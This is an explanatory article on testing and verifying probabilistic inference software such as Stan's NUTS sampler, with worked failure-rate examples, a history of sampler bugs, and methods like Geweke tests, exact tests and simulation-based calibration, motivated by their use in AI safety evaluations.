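# Testing and verifying probabilistic inference software used in AI safety

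## Probabilistic programs, inference engines and silent errors

Probabilistic inference software computes probabilities from a statistical model and data. An analyst describes how the data could have arisen, leaving some quantities unknown, and the software works out which values of those quantities are plausible given the data. Epidemiologists, geneticists and election forecasters all use it. The output is usually an estimate with an interval around it. If the software or the model contains a mistake, the estimate and interval usually still look believable. A mistake that changes the answer without causing a crash, a warning or an absurd figure is a silent error.

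Some AI safety evaluators use such software to put error bars on test results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Bayesian intervals for small benchmarks, because the usual normal approximation tends to give error bars that are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. Risk modellers use it to combine uncertain probabilities for the steps that lead from an AI capability to a harm. Some researchers have also proposed guardrails that would compute the probability that an AI system's next action causes harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. In all these uses, a decision may depend on a figure that nobody can check by looking at it.

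### A failure rate from 100 trials

Suppose an evaluator puts an AI system through 100 trials of a task and it fails in 3. The observed rate is 3%, but another 100 trials might well give 1 failure or 6. Bayesian inference treats the true failure rate, θ, as an unknown with a probability distribution of its own. The distribution before the data is the prior. A uniform prior makes every rate between 0 and 1 equally plausible. The likelihood is the probability of the data for each possible value of θ. If the trials are independent it is proportional to θ³(1 − θ)⁹⁷. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution after the data:

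posterior = prior × likelihood ÷ marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. It is a single number (here 1/101), and dividing by it makes the posterior add up to 1.

The posterior in this case is Beta(4, 98), where the first number is the failures plus one and the second is the successes plus one. Its mean is 4/102, or 3.9%. Cutting off 5% of the probability at each end leaves a 90% interval from 1.4% to 7.5%. Bowyer and colleagues give the same formula for AI evaluations and a few lines of Python to compute the interval. A developer who would deploy the system only if the upper end of the interval were below 7% would not deploy it.

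The same model makes a short probabilistic program, which is code that states a statistical model. This one is in Stan, a widely used probabilistic programming language:

```
data {
  int<lower=0> trials;
  int<lower=0, upper=trials> failures;
}
parameters {
  real<lower=0, upper=1> rate;
}
model {
  rate ~ beta(1, 1);
  failures ~ binomial(trials, rate);
}
```

The first block declares the data and the second declares the unknown. In the third, each tilde links a quantity to its distribution, and beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior. The program does not specify how to find the posterior. The inference engine is the part of the software that computes or approximates the posterior for whatever model it receives. PyMC, Pyro and NumPyro separate the model from the inference engine in much the same way, but their users write the model in Python.

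### What the engine does when there is no formula

The Beta formula exists because a uniform prior and the likelihood of independent trials combine into a simple algebraic form, and small changes to the model break it. Suppose the 100 trials are ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and some tasks are harder than others. Bowyer and colleagues' model for such grouped questions would have twelve unknowns: an overall rate, a parameter for how much the tasks differ, and a rate for each task. Prior times likelihood is still easy to evaluate at any one point, but the marginal likelihood is now an integral over twelve dimensions, and a grid with 100 values per unknown would need 10²⁴ evaluations. Algebra can remove ten of the twelve unknowns from this model, but an inference engine also has to accept models where this is impossible. *Sampling the Funnel* (Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida, 2026), a survey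 of sampling algorithms, puts the number of unknowns in realistic applications at anywhere from a few to several thousand.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing the integral by drawing random samples from the posterior. The simplest version starts from a current value of the unknowns, proposes a nearby value at random, and divides the proposed value's prior times likelihood by the current value's. It always accepts the move if this ratio is at least 1, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the ratio. For a move from a failure rate of 3% to 6%, the ratio is 2³ × (0.94/0.97)⁹⁷, or about 0.38, so the algorithm accepts the move about 38% of the time and otherwise records 3% again. The marginal likelihood would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and the algorithm doesn't need to compute it. In the long run, the share of draws in any region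 matches the posterior probability of that region, and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the draws approximate the ends of the 90% interval.

Samplers that take random steps are slow when there are many unknowns. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead treats the current value as the position of a particle, gives it a random push, and follows its path using the gradient, the slope of the log posterior in each direction. It is hard to choose how long to follow the path, and *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (Hoffman and Gelman, 2011) removes that choice. Its algorithm, NUTS, extends the path forwards or backwards at random, doubling its length each time, until the path starts to turn back on itself. Hoffman and Gelman point out that simply running forwards, stopping at the first turn and keeping the end point would break the reversibility that guarantees convergence to the right distribution. Much of their algorithm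 is bookkeeping to restore reversibility, and an implementation that omitted it could still produce smooth, plausible draws.

NUTS is the default sampler in Stan and PyMC, though Stan now runs a descendant of the original 2011 algorithm. The blog post *Anatomy of a Probabilistic Programming Framework* notes that Stan's version uses a different rule to pick points along the path and a different stopping criterion. A proof about the 2011 algorithm therefore does not automatically cover Stan's current version.

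MCMC is exact only in the limit of an endless run, so the software also reports figures on how far a finite run has got:

- Effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same precision as the dependent draws in hand.
- R-hat compares the variation between several chains, started from different places, with the variation inside each chain. It is close to 1 when they agree.
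- A divergent transition is a simulated path whose numerical error has passed a set limit. It suggests that the posterior curves too sharply for the step size, and that the draws may be missing a region.

Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, advise running at least four chains and using the draws only if R-hat is below 1.01 and the effective sample size is above 400. Sampling problems can be obvious. In *Illustration of simple problematic posteriors*, a logistic regression of about a dozen lines produces over 400 divergent transitions in each of its four chains.

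Stan's *Hello, World!* shows a clean run that fits essentially the model above to ten observations, two of them ones. Four chains give 4,000 draws, equivalent to about 1,500 independent draws, with a mean of 0.255 and a Monte Carlo standard error (the expected error from using finitely many draws) of 0.003. R-hat is 1.0003, and the diagnostic tool reports no problems. The exact posterior is Beta(3, 9), which has a mean of 0.25. The estimate is therefore off by 1.6 standard errors, and about one correct run in nine would be off by at least that much.

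Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation, as the review *Variational Inference* (2016) describes. The software takes a family of simple distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. This is fast, but if the posterior lies outside the family, extra computing cannot remove the error. A common choice is the mean-field family, which treats the unknowns as independent. *Frequentist Asymptotics of Variational Laplace* (2025) credits Wang and Blei with a general proof that the best member of such a family understates the variance whenever the true posterior has dependence that the family leaves out. For example, for two unknowns with a bell-shaped posterior and a correlation of 0.9, the approximation gives intervals 44% as wide as they should be, and a nominal 90% interval holds only about 53% of the posterior probability.

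Neural inference, usually called amortised inference, moves the work into a training phase. The analyst draws values of the unknowns from the prior, simulates a dataset from each, and trains a neural network to go from a dataset back to a distribution over the unknowns. For the failure rate, the training set would hold many pairs such as "θ = 4.2%, 5 failures". Given "3 failures", the trained network should return something close to Beta(4, 98). The same network can then be used for any new observation from the same simulator and prior, which makes the method attractive for epidemic modelling in *Simulation-based inference for rapid Bayesian parameter estimation in epidemiological models* (2026). However, the estimates can be highly inaccurate if simulated training data are scarce or the model is wrong for the data, according to *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*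 (2026). To reduce this risk, the procedure in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) starts with the network, applies diagnostics to each result, and sends datasets with doubtful results on to slower methods, with MCMC as the last resort. It took half a day to finish a set of problems that would have taken MCMC alone about ten days of GPU time.

### Where an error can enter

Several layers of code separate the analyst's idea from the printed interval. *Anatomy of a Probabilistic Programming Framework* lists six parts of the software: a language, a library of distributions and transformations, inference algorithms, optimisers, automatic computation of gradients, and diagnostics. The user adds a model, some settings and usually a script that summarises the draws. The table below shows one invented fault in each layer, using the failure-rate example.

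| Layer | Invented fault | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| (no fault) | | Mean 3.9%, 90% interval 1.4% to 7.5% |
| Model code | The author pastes in the likelihood line twice | Mean 3.5%, interval 1.6% to 5.8% |
| Translation into a density | The compiler omits a correction for a change of scale | Mean 3.0%, interval 0.8% to 6.2% |
| Mathematical functions and gradients | The likelihood function uses −θ in place of log(1 − θ) | Mean 4.1%, interval 1.4% to 8.0% |
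| Sampler | After a rejected move, the sampler does not record the old value again | A smooth but distorted histogram, and chains that agree |
| Settings and run length | The user keeps only 20 draws | A mean near 4%, and an interval that shifts with every random seed |
| Summary of the output | The script takes the 10th and 90th percentiles and labels them a 90% interval | Mean 3.9%, interval 1.7% to 6.5% |

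Three of these faults bring the upper end below 7%, so a system that should fail the developer's threshold passes it. R-hat, effective sample size and divergences would look normal for all three.

Every tilde statement in Stan adds a term to the log density, so the pasted line makes the model count the 100 trials as 200, and the interval becomes too narrow. Real programs have subtler bugs. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (Jarma, Dall and colleagues, 2026) opens with a short PyMC program for a textbook problem, estimating the concentration of organisms in a liquid, and then points out a small bug in it. The prior looks uninformative for the concentration, but behaves differently once the program converts the concentration into the probability that a sample shows growth.

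The translation layer is the one that users see least. NUTS needs parameters that can take any real value, but a failure rate has to stay between 0 and 1. Stan's *Constraint Transforms* explains that the compiler therefore replaces θ with its log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), and multiplies the density by the Jacobian, θ(1 − θ), to correct for the change of scale. Without the Jacobian, the engine samples correctly from Beta(3, 97), which is the wrong distribution. Even when the transform is mathematically correct, rounding can cause errors. Stan can return a variance of exactly 0 for a parameter that the program declares to be positive.

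Replacing log(1 − θ) with −θ is nearly harmless when failures are rare, because the two are almost equal for small θ. A test that used only rare failures would therefore miss the fault. For a system with 50 failures in 100 trials, it would put the estimated failure rate near 90%. In Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a faulty gradient mostly slows sampling, because the gradient only guides the proposals and the final accept-or-reject step uses the density itself. Variational inference has no such step, so a faulty gradient would make it converge to the wrong distribution.

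The sampler fault matters more than it appears to. A sampler that omits repeated states gives too little weight to the regions where it should have stayed longer. Every chain has the same bias, so the chains agree and R-hat stays near 1. Sampler faults also reach released software. For example, several versions of Stan shipped with one that biased the draws.

The most familiar problem on the list is a run that is too short. In *Debugging Probabilistic Programs* (2017), Nandi, Grossman and colleagues estimated a single probability with 200 samples and got an interval from 0.78 to 0.88. With 8,321 samples, the interval narrowed to 0.83 to 0.85. The first interval was too wide for the check the program had to make, though it was not exactly wrong.

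### Wrong computation, unfinished computation, wrong model

The faults above belong to two different kinds of failure, and there is one more kind that none of them illustrates.

Sometimes the software computes the wrong posterior, meaning one that does not match the model the analyst intended. The cause can be a copy-and-paste mistake in the model code or a missing Jacobian in the compiler. Running the program for longer only estimates the wrong posterior more precisely. Convergence diagnostics do not help much either. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) observes that they cannot protect against a program that the engine computes correctly but that encodes a different model from the one its author meant.

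Sometimes the approximation has not converged. The code is right and the draws would approach the right posterior in time, but the run stopped too early or the chains never reached part of the distribution. More draws, or a reformulated model, can cure this. (Variational inference fits the scheme less neatly. Its optimiser may have finished, and the distance that remains comes from the family of distributions.)

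Sometimes the model does not fit the world, which statisticians call misspecification. Suppose that all 3 failures in the 100 trials came from one of the ten tasks. Beta(4, 98) is still the exact posterior for the model, but the model assumed independent trials, and these were not. The observed 3% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points if the trials are independent, but 3.0 points when calculated from the ten task averages. The stated interval is therefore much too narrow as a forecast for new tasks, and no test of the software would show it. Jarma and colleagues recall a published case in which Lin and colleagues analysed gene activity in 2014. A year later, Gilad and Mizrahi-Man found that the sequencing batches had overlapped with the species under comparison, a problem that undermined the conclusions and that a flawless inference engine would not have fixed.

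In practice the three are hard to tell apart. A model that fits the data badly often has a posterior that is hard to sample, so misspecification often shows up as divergences or slow chains. The statistician Andrew Gelman calls this the folk theorem of statistical computing. A researcher in the focus group behind *All About That Bayes* (2026) reported that every such strange error had come from their own misunderstanding of how the data arose. But these symptoms don't prove that a model is misspecified, because programming errors cause them too. Stan's *How to Diagnose and Resolve Convergence Problems* says a problem is almost as likely to come from a programming error as from the statistics.

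*Bayesian Workflow* recommends fitting a model first to data simulated from it with known parameter values, which helps separate computational errors from model misspecification. Because the model is correct for these data by construction, any failure must come from the computation or from limits on what the data can reveal about the parameters. Passing this test does not show whether the model is misspecified for the real data.

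### The oracle problem

Testing a program requires a way to decide whether its output is correct, which software engineers call a test oracle. For a sorting routine, the oracle is a simple check that the list is in order. For the failure rate, it is the formula for Beta(4, 98). The model with a separate rate for each task has no such formula, which is why the analyst used an inference engine. Jarma and colleagues describe this as the main obstacle to automated testing of probabilistic models, because people use these programs where no analytical specification exists.

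Testers can check an inference engine in several ways, but each can miss errors. They can run it on problems with known answers, but those problems are easy, and the code that handles harder ones may never run. They can compare two engines, but this won't reveal a fault that both share, and if the results differ, it is not obvious which is correct. They can also ask an expert, who will notice that a failure rate of 300% is impossible but not that a plausible rate of 3.0% is wrong. Expert judgment is weakest on new questions, where a surprising number could be either a discovery or a bug.

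Randomness makes testing harder even when the right answer is known. In the run from Stan's documentation, the estimate was 0.255 and the true value was 0.250. The gap is most likely due to chance, but a small bug in the sampler could also have produced it, and a tester couldn't tell which from this run alone. The standard error was 0.003, so a bug that shifted the mean by 0.001 would go unnoticed. To detect such a shift at three standard errors, a tester would need about 130,000 effective draws, even for this model, which has one unknown and ten data points.

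## Testing an inference engine against known answers

In December 2016 Stan's developers discovered that their last several releases had a biased sampler, which slightly understated the posterior variance. Bob Carpenter told users in *Stan 2.10 through 2.13 have broken samplers* that 2.09 was the last version known to sample properly.

A change to NUTS introduced the fault. The algorithm simulates a path through the space of unknowns and picks one point on it as the next draw. The original version picks a random height below the density at the current point, then chooses evenly among the points on the path whose density exceeds that height (slice sampling). From version 2.10 on, Stan chose points with probability proportional to their density (multinomial sampling). Because the path grows by doubling, the software makes this choice in stages, which follow different rules. Let w_old and w_new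 be the total density of the points in the older and newer parts of the path. A developer explains in the forum thread *Multinomial sampling when joining a new tree in dynamic NUTS implementation* that the software uses the ratio w_new/(w_new + w_old) while it builds a new stretch of path, but w_new/w_old when it joins the finished stretch to the rest, which favours points far from the start. A programmer who used the second ratio in both places would get plausible draws from the wrong distribution.

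The developers found and fixed a larger bug in version 2.10, but the subtler one remained until a user, Matthew Becker, reported it. Carpenter at first advised going back to 2.09 or switching to static Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the older method with a fixed path length, which still worked. His colleague Michael Betancourt disagreed about static HMC, saying it performs so badly on hard problems that the biased NUTS was still the better choice. The repaired version was released on 26 December, and the release notes by Lee, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *stan-dev/stan v2.14.0*, list the fix as "NUTS sampler broken".

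Betancourt also explained that nobody had noticed the bug because the means were right and the variances only a little too small, so the bias would show only in runs with thousands of effective draws, far more than the team usually recommended. Carpenter was still "mortified" because he thought the team should have been able to catch it. An earlier NUTS bug, in Stan 2.0.0 and 2.0.1, had also made posterior uncertainty too small, and the announcement of version 2.1.0, reproduced in *Stan workshops at UCLA (6/23) and UCI (6/24)*, promised that new tests would stop that problem from recurring.

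### How many draws it takes to see a wrong variance

Betancourt's explanation can be checked with a short calculation. If n independent draws come from a normal distribution, the estimate of their variance has a relative standard error of about √(2/n). Suppose the sampler understates the variance by 5%. For the shortfall to equal three standard errors,

3 × √(2/n) = 0.05, so n = 2 × (3/0.05)² = 7,200

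The run in Stan's documentation described above had about 1,500 effective draws, so its variance estimate would have a standard error of 3.7%. A fault that changed the variance by 5% would shift the estimate by only 1.4 standard errors, too little to prompt an investigation. At 400 effective draws, the minimum that Vehtari and colleagues advise, the standard error is 7.1%, which is larger than the change caused by the fault.

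Even 7,200 draws is optimistic. With that many, the expected shortfall equals three standard errors, so a test would detect it only about half the time. Detecting it nine times in ten takes about twice as many draws. Distributions with heavier tails need more draws to reach the same three-standard-error threshold (18,000 for a double exponential). These counts refer to the effective sample size for the variance, which can differ from the one for the mean. In the forum thread *Subtree acceptance probablity in base_nuts.hpp:166*, a developer notes that the rule favouring distant points raises the effective sample size for means but slightly lowers it for variances.

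The fault would change few applied conclusions. A variance 5% too low makes intervals about 2.5% too narrow, so a nominal 90% interval holds 89.1% of the posterior. But if a test suite can't detect a 5% error in the variance, passing it doesn't guarantee that the next error will be as harmless.

### Tolerances for a random output

A test of a sampler usually subtracts the known answer from the estimate and divides by the Monte Carlo standard error. The test fails if the result is beyond some limit. With a limit of three, a correct engine fails one check in 370. A suite of 200 independent checks would therefore fail on 42% of runs even if the engine were correct, and developers would learn to rerun it until it passed. Keeping the suite's false-alarm rate to one in a thousand requires a limit of about 4.6 standard errors on each check. At that limit, an even chance of detecting the 5% variance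 fault requires 16,600 effective draws.

A developer has to balance false alarms against missed faults and computing time. In *Unit Testing for MCMC and other Monte Carlo Methods*, Gandy and Scott (2020) improve this tradeoff by testing in stages. With their default settings, the first round fails the engine only if the p-value is below 1.4 in a million, and passes it if the p-value is above about 0.15. Anything in between leads to another round with four times as many draws. The threshold for failure rises about sevenfold with each round, up to a maximum of seven rounds. A correct engine fails the full test at most once in 100,000 times, and testing it takes on average 68.5% more draws than a single round.

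In their simulations, a single test of 10,000 independent draws caught a standard deviation that was 5% too small in 0.7% of attempts. The staged version, with the same false-alarm rate and the same average amount of computation for a correct sampler, caught it in 88.7%. Both used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and is poor at detecting small errors in spread. A direct check of the variance on the same 10,000 draws would catch this fault more than 99% of the time. A general-purpose test doesn't require the developer to guess what might be wrong, but it is much less sensitive than a test of the right quantity.

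### Exact answers and synthetic targets

The quickest checks compare exact values instead of random samples. Many samplers use Gibbs sampling, which updates one unknown at a time by drawing it from its conditional distribution given all the others. For any two values of that unknown, with the others held fixed, the ratio of the conditional densities must equal the ratio of the joint densities. Grosse and Duvenaud (2014), in *Testing MCMC code*, pick random values and check this equality to ten decimal places. When they planted a typo in a variance formula, 0.51 in place of 0.5, the check failed immediately and showed which function contained the error. The check works only if the code keeps the probability formulas separate from the sampling loop.

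For small discrete models, a program can enumerate every random choice the engine could make. Bouchard-Côté, Chern and colleagues (2019) do this in *Blang*, a probabilistic programming language for objects such as evolutionary trees, to test a sampler's estimate of the marginal likelihood. On one tiny model, the sampler had 23,868 possible executions. The average estimate over all of them, weighted by their probabilities, was 0.345, which matched the true value to 13 decimal places.

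The next tests use models whose exact posterior is known. For 3 failures in 100 trials and a uniform prior, the engine should reproduce Beta(4, 98). Starting from the model's source code tests the compiler, the change of scale and the sampler together. Large faults need few draws to detect. For example, omitting the Jacobian for the change of scale moves the mean from 3.9% to 3.0%, about half a posterior standard deviation, which about 40 effective draws can detect at three standard errors. The test should also compare the average of the squared parameter with its exact value, because the variance depends on it and Hamiltonian samplers can estimate means very well while estimating squares badly.

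These models are limited as tests because their posteriors have simple shapes. Papp (2025), in *A flexible distribution family for testing MCMC implementations*, makes harder targets whose answers are still known by applying transformations to a standard normal distribution. One stretches the tails, another bends the distribution into a funnel, and others shift, rotate or mix the results. Each resulting distribution has a formula for its density and gradient. To get accurate reference samples, the tester passes an evenly spread sequence of points through the same transformations.

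Papp then divides the range of a chosen quantity into bins and compares the share of MCMC draws in each bin with the shares in 20 to 50 reference samples of the same size. He tried this on his own implementation of NUTS, using an even mixture of a ten-dimensional funnel and a ten-dimensional normal as the target. The shares from the correct code stayed within the spread of the reference samples, while those from a version with a deliberate typo in a probability calculation did not. He had caught similar real mistakes while writing the package. Since the target is a bare density, with no prior, model or data, the method tests the sampler but not the translation of a model into a density. It also covers only continuous distributions.

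### Stored reference draws

Synthetic distributions may not resemble the posteriors that analysts work with. *posteriordb* (Magnusson, Torgander and colleagues, 2024) collects 147 posteriors from 91 datasets and 120 models, including epidemic models and Bayesian neural networks. It stores reference draws for 46 of the posteriors, so developers can run a new engine on the same model and data and compare its results with those draws.

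A few of the models in posteriordb allow exact sampling. For the rest, the reference draws come from a long run of Stan's own NUTS, which must have at least 10,000 draws per parameter, correlation between successive draws below 0.05 in absolute value, R-hat below 1.01, no divergent transitions and an acceptable value on another diagnostic of how well the sampler explores. All of these conditions concern convergence and independence, so a long run of Stan 2.12 could have met every one while understating the variance. Magnusson and colleagues rank MCMC draws as the last resort, behind known formulas and independent samples, and suggest verifying them by other means such as simulation-based calibration. Agreement with posteriordb therefore shows mainly that a new engine matches Stan, an older and well-tested engine.

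The reference answers also have limited precision. With 10,000 independent draws, the standard error of a reference variance is 1.4%. If the engine under test also supplies 10,000 draws, the difference between the two variances has a standard error of 2%, so a 5% error in a single parameter's variance falls below a three-standard-error threshold of 6%. Tests that pool many parameters or models can detect smaller errors, provided the fault shifts all the estimates in the same direction.

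### Simulating parameters and data together

For a model with no formula and no trusted reference, there is still something known exactly, which is the joint distribution of parameters and data that the model itself specifies. John Geweke built a test on this in *Getting it right* (2004), and used it to find and correct errors in two published articles. The test simulates parameter–data pairs in two ways:

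1. Draw the parameters from the prior, then draw data from the likelihood given those parameters. Repeat from scratch each time.
2. Start with one such pair. Update the parameters with the engine under test, given the current data. Then discard the data and draw new data given the new parameters. Keep alternating.

If the engine is right, both procedures draw pairs of parameters and data from the same joint distribution, so the averages of any function of these pairs should agree. The tester needs code to draw from the prior and simulate data, and an engine that accepts new data at every step.

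The alternation makes small errors grow. Suppose the engine for the failure-rate model counts every trial twice, as with the pasted likelihood line in the earlier table. Under the uniform prior, the failure rate has a variance of 0.0833. One pass through the faulty engine gives 0.0841, which is 1% too high. But the next dataset is generated from the distorted rates, the engine distorts them again, and after many rounds the variance settles at 0.107, 28% too high. Grosse and Duvenaud's typo in the variance formula compounds in the same way. It makes the noise variance about 2% too large at the first update and about 4% too large at the second, and the variance soon explodes.

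The same feedback makes the results hard to judge. In the failure-rate model with 100 trials, a correct engine moves the rate so little per round that successive values have a correlation of 0.98, and 10,000 rounds give about as much information about the mean as 100 independent draws. If the tester underestimates this dependence, correct engines fail. Gandy and Scott found that Geweke's test rejected a correct sampler about half the time on a strongly correlated model, although its nominal false-alarm rate was 1%. Using fewer observations helps because they constrain the parameters less. Grosse and Duvenaud avoid formal tests and compare the two sets of draws on a plot. They also warn that a failure doesn't show where the bug is, so they run this comparison only after the quicker checks pass.

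Geweke's test can detect errors that checking each formula in isolation would miss. *Time-Varying Structural Vector Autoregressions and Monetary Policy* (Del Negro and Primiceri, 2013) corrected the algorithm that Primiceri had published in 2005 for a widely used macroeconomic model. Each step was correct by itself, but the steps ran in the wrong order, so one of them omitted a variable that it should have taken into account. Geweke's test confirmed that the old order was wrong and the new one right. The corrected estimates were similar to the originals, though some varied more smoothly over time.

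### Exact tests

Two groups removed the dependence between rounds in almost the same way. Bouchard-Côté and colleagues call their method the exact invariance test, and Gandy and Scott call theirs the exact two-sample test. Both draw parameters from the prior and then data from the likelihood. Because this pair comes from the joint distribution, the parameters are an exact draw from the posterior given those data. The tester runs the engine from these parameters for a fixed number of steps. A correct engine leaves the posterior unchanged, so the final parameters are also an exact posterior draw, however slowly the chain moves. The tester stores the final parameters with the data, repeats the process from a new prior draw, and at the end compares the stored pairs with pairs drawn directly from the prior and likelihood.

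In the exact invariance test, all the pairs are independent, so ordinary statistical tests apply and the false-alarm rate is controlled. The engine must accept a given starting point and keep its settings fixed during the run, so any automatic tuning must be switched off. If a sampler combines several kinds of move, each can be tested separately, which helps locate bugs. Geweke's test often can't do this, because it requires a chain that can reach the whole distribution. Blang runs the exact invariance test automatically on all the distributions in its library.

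The choice of quantity to compare strongly affects how easily a test detects a fault. For the engine that counts trials twice, comparing only the failure rates requires detecting the 1% change in variance, which takes about 76,000 pairs at three standard errors. The same fault halves the squared gap between the true and observed rates, and a few hundred pairs are plenty to detect that change. Gandy and Scott saw the same pattern with a wrong conditional variance. Of the five functions they compared in the two-sample test, only the likelihood, which depends on both the data and the parameters, revealed the error.

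Gandy and Scott also devised a rank test for faults that cancel out on average. The tester puts the exact draw at a random position in a chain of length L, then runs the engine outwards in both directions to fill the other positions. If the engine is correct and reversible (a chain looks statistically the same run backwards), the rank of the exact draw among the L values is equally likely to be anything from 1 to L. Metropolis and Hamiltonian samplers are reversible. A Gibbs sampler that updates its unknowns in a fixed order is not, and the rank test rejected a correct one 77% of the time.

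The table gives rejection rates, using all five functions together, for samplers that update unknowns in random order. The nominal false-alarm rate is 1%. The "half-distribution" sampler draws each value from either the left or right half of its conditional distribution, chosen at random.

| Test | Correct sampler | Wrong mean | Wrong variance | Half-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact two-sample | 0.7% | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
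| Exact rank | 0.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Geweke | 52.3% | 100% | 100% | 51.6% |

Geweke's test has an advantage when errors build up. In one case, the sampler assumed a prior with the wrong mean, but the data were so informative that this barely changed any single posterior. The exact tests caught the mistake less than 2% of the time, while Geweke's caught it 91% of the time (with a false-alarm rate of 10%). Redrawing the data between steps inside the exact tests and running them longer raised their detection rate to 97% or more.

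Such tests could have prevented a long-lived error in signal processing. In 1999 Andrieu and Doucet published a sampler for the number of sine waves in a noisy signal. Its acceptance rule lacked a factor that depends on the current number of waves, so it favoured too few of them. At least nine later papers used the same rule before Roodaki and colleagues pointed out the error in 2013. Gandy and Scott ran both exact tests on the original sampler with 1,000 repetitions each. The two-sample test gave a p-value of about one in a million, and the rank test gave 2 × 10⁻¹⁷³. With the missing factor added, neither test detected an error.

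### Easy targets and hard ones

An engine can pass all its tests on easy posteriors and still fail on the one an analyst needs. The standard example is the funnel, in which one unknown sets the scale of all the others, so a step size that suits the wide part is far too large for the narrow part. Magnusson and colleagues note that random-walk Metropolis, Gibbs and Hamiltonian samplers all fail on it in any practical run, although each is correct in theory. They also regret including so many simple cases in posteriordb at first, and now put about two-thirds of its posteriors in the more challenging group.

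If a test suite includes funnels, a correct sampler will fail on them too, and the developer can't tell slow exploration from a bug. Papp therefore mixed his funnel with a normal distribution, which leaves an awkward shape that a working NUTS sampler can still handle. Another remedy is to rewrite the model. The usual version of "eight schools", a textbook comparison of coaching programmes, produces a funnel. posteriordb takes its reference draws from a mathematically equivalent version without one, so developers can test engines on the difficult version against a reliable answer. The hardest cases, such as clustering models with many separate peaks, have no reference draws.

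The exact tests can run on difficult models because they start from a correct draw and don't need the chain to converge. This makes them good at finding coding errors in parts of the engine that simple models don't use. For the same reason, an engine that never moved from its starting point would pass. Geweke's test would catch this failure because the parameters would stay at a single value. Developers have to measure separately whether the engine explores a hard posterior.

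Bidirectional Monte Carlo is one way to test an inference engine against known answers. Roger Grosse presented it to the Stan team in 2017, according to the developers' blog post *stan weekly roundup 23 june 2017*. The method simulates data from the model, so that an exact posterior draw is available. It then moves gradually from the prior to the posterior, and from the exact draw back to the prior. One direction tends to underestimate the marginal likelihood and the other to overestimate it. A wide gap between the two estimates means that the sampler has not explored the posterior properly.

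Developers also choose which of these tests to run based on how much time and computation they take. The R package greta has a Geweke test for all its samplers, but it runs only in release checks. According to a comment in the test file, *test posteriors geweke*, the method still needs updating for the current version of TensorFlow, the library greta is built on. After the 2016 fault, Stan's developers added two tests for the bugs they had fixed. Carpenter asked for a broader, end-to-end comparison with models whose answers are known.

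## Simulation-based calibration step by step

The comparison Carpenter asked for needs models with known answers, but most models that analysts fit don't have them. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) avoids this problem by using simulated data. A tester repeatedly draws parameter values from the prior, simulates a dataset from them, runs the engine on that dataset, and records the rank of the true value among the engine's draws. If the model code and the engine are both correct, every rank is equally likely. Unlike the exact tests, SBC allows the engine to warm up and tune itself as it would on real data.

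### Why the true value is also a posterior draw

Let θ̃ be the value that the tester draws from the prior, y the data simulated from it, and θ one draw from a correct engine. Their joint density is

p(θ̃) × p(y | θ̃) × p(θ | y)

The first two factors are a prior and a likelihood. By Bayes' theorem, their product equals the marginal likelihood times the posterior, so the joint density is also

p(y) × p(θ̃ | y) × p(θ | y)

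Swapping θ̃ and θ leaves the second line unchanged. Given the data, both are independent draws from the posterior, even though one of them generated the data. If the engine supplies S independent draws, the true value is one of S + 1 draws from the same distribution and is equally likely to fall in any position when they are sorted. Its rank, the number of engine draws below it, therefore takes each value from 0 to S with probability 1/(S + 1). This holds for any S and for any continuous quantity computed from the parameters.

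Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, derive the method this way. They warn that other papers often confuse the identity with a different one, that the posterior averaged over simulated datasets equals the prior. For example, let the prior on θ be N(0, 1), where the second number is the variance, and let y be a single observation of θ with noise of variance 1. The posterior is then N(y/2, 1/2). Suppose a sign error makes the engine draw from N(−y/2, 1/2) instead. Averaged over datasets, its draws still follow N(0, 1), so comparing them with the prior would not reveal the error. The ranks reveal it because more than half of the true values land in the lowest or highest tenth of the ranks, compared with a fifth for a correct engine.

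Uniform ranks also mean that 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, but only on average over the prior. In the normal model, a correct 90% interval contains a true value of 0 in 98% of datasets and a true value of 2 in only 63%. A tester who simulated every dataset from a true value of 2 would wrongly conclude that the engine was broken.

A single dataset is even less informative. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the true value is 0 and the data happen to be y = 2.1. The correct 80% interval runs from 0.14 to 1.96, which excludes the true value. A program that mistakenly sets both variances to 10 gives an interval from −1.8 to 3.9, which includes it.

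### The algorithm and its settings

The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
for n = 1 to N:
    truth   = one draw from the prior
    data    = one dataset simulated from truth
    draws   = S roughly independent draws from the engine, given data
    rank[n] = number of draws smaller than truth
compare rank[1], ..., rank[N] with a uniform distribution on 0, ..., S
```

In one round of the normal model, suppose the true value drawn from the prior is 0.80 and the noise is 0.60. The observation is then 1.40 and the posterior is N(0.70, 1/2). The engine might return the nine draws −0.31, 0.02, 0.24, 0.48, 0.66, 0.79, 1.05, 1.33 and 1.87. Six of them are below 0.80, so the rank is 6. A single rank is almost no evidence of whether the engine is correct, so the tester repeats the round many times. If the model has several parameters, the tester records a separate list of ranks for each, using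 the same fits. The tester can also rank other quantities, such as the difference between two failure rates, or functions of both parameters and data, which catch faults that the parameters alone miss.

**Number of datasets.** Talts and colleagues used 10,000 datasets for three of their experiments and 1,000 for a slower one. *The Three Hundred Project* (2026), which estimates the expansion rate of the universe from mock observations of galaxy clusters, used 200 and found ranks consistent with a uniform distribution. With 200 datasets, the measured coverage of a 90% interval has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so you could easily miss a true coverage of 86%. With 1,000 datasets, the standard error is 0.9 points.

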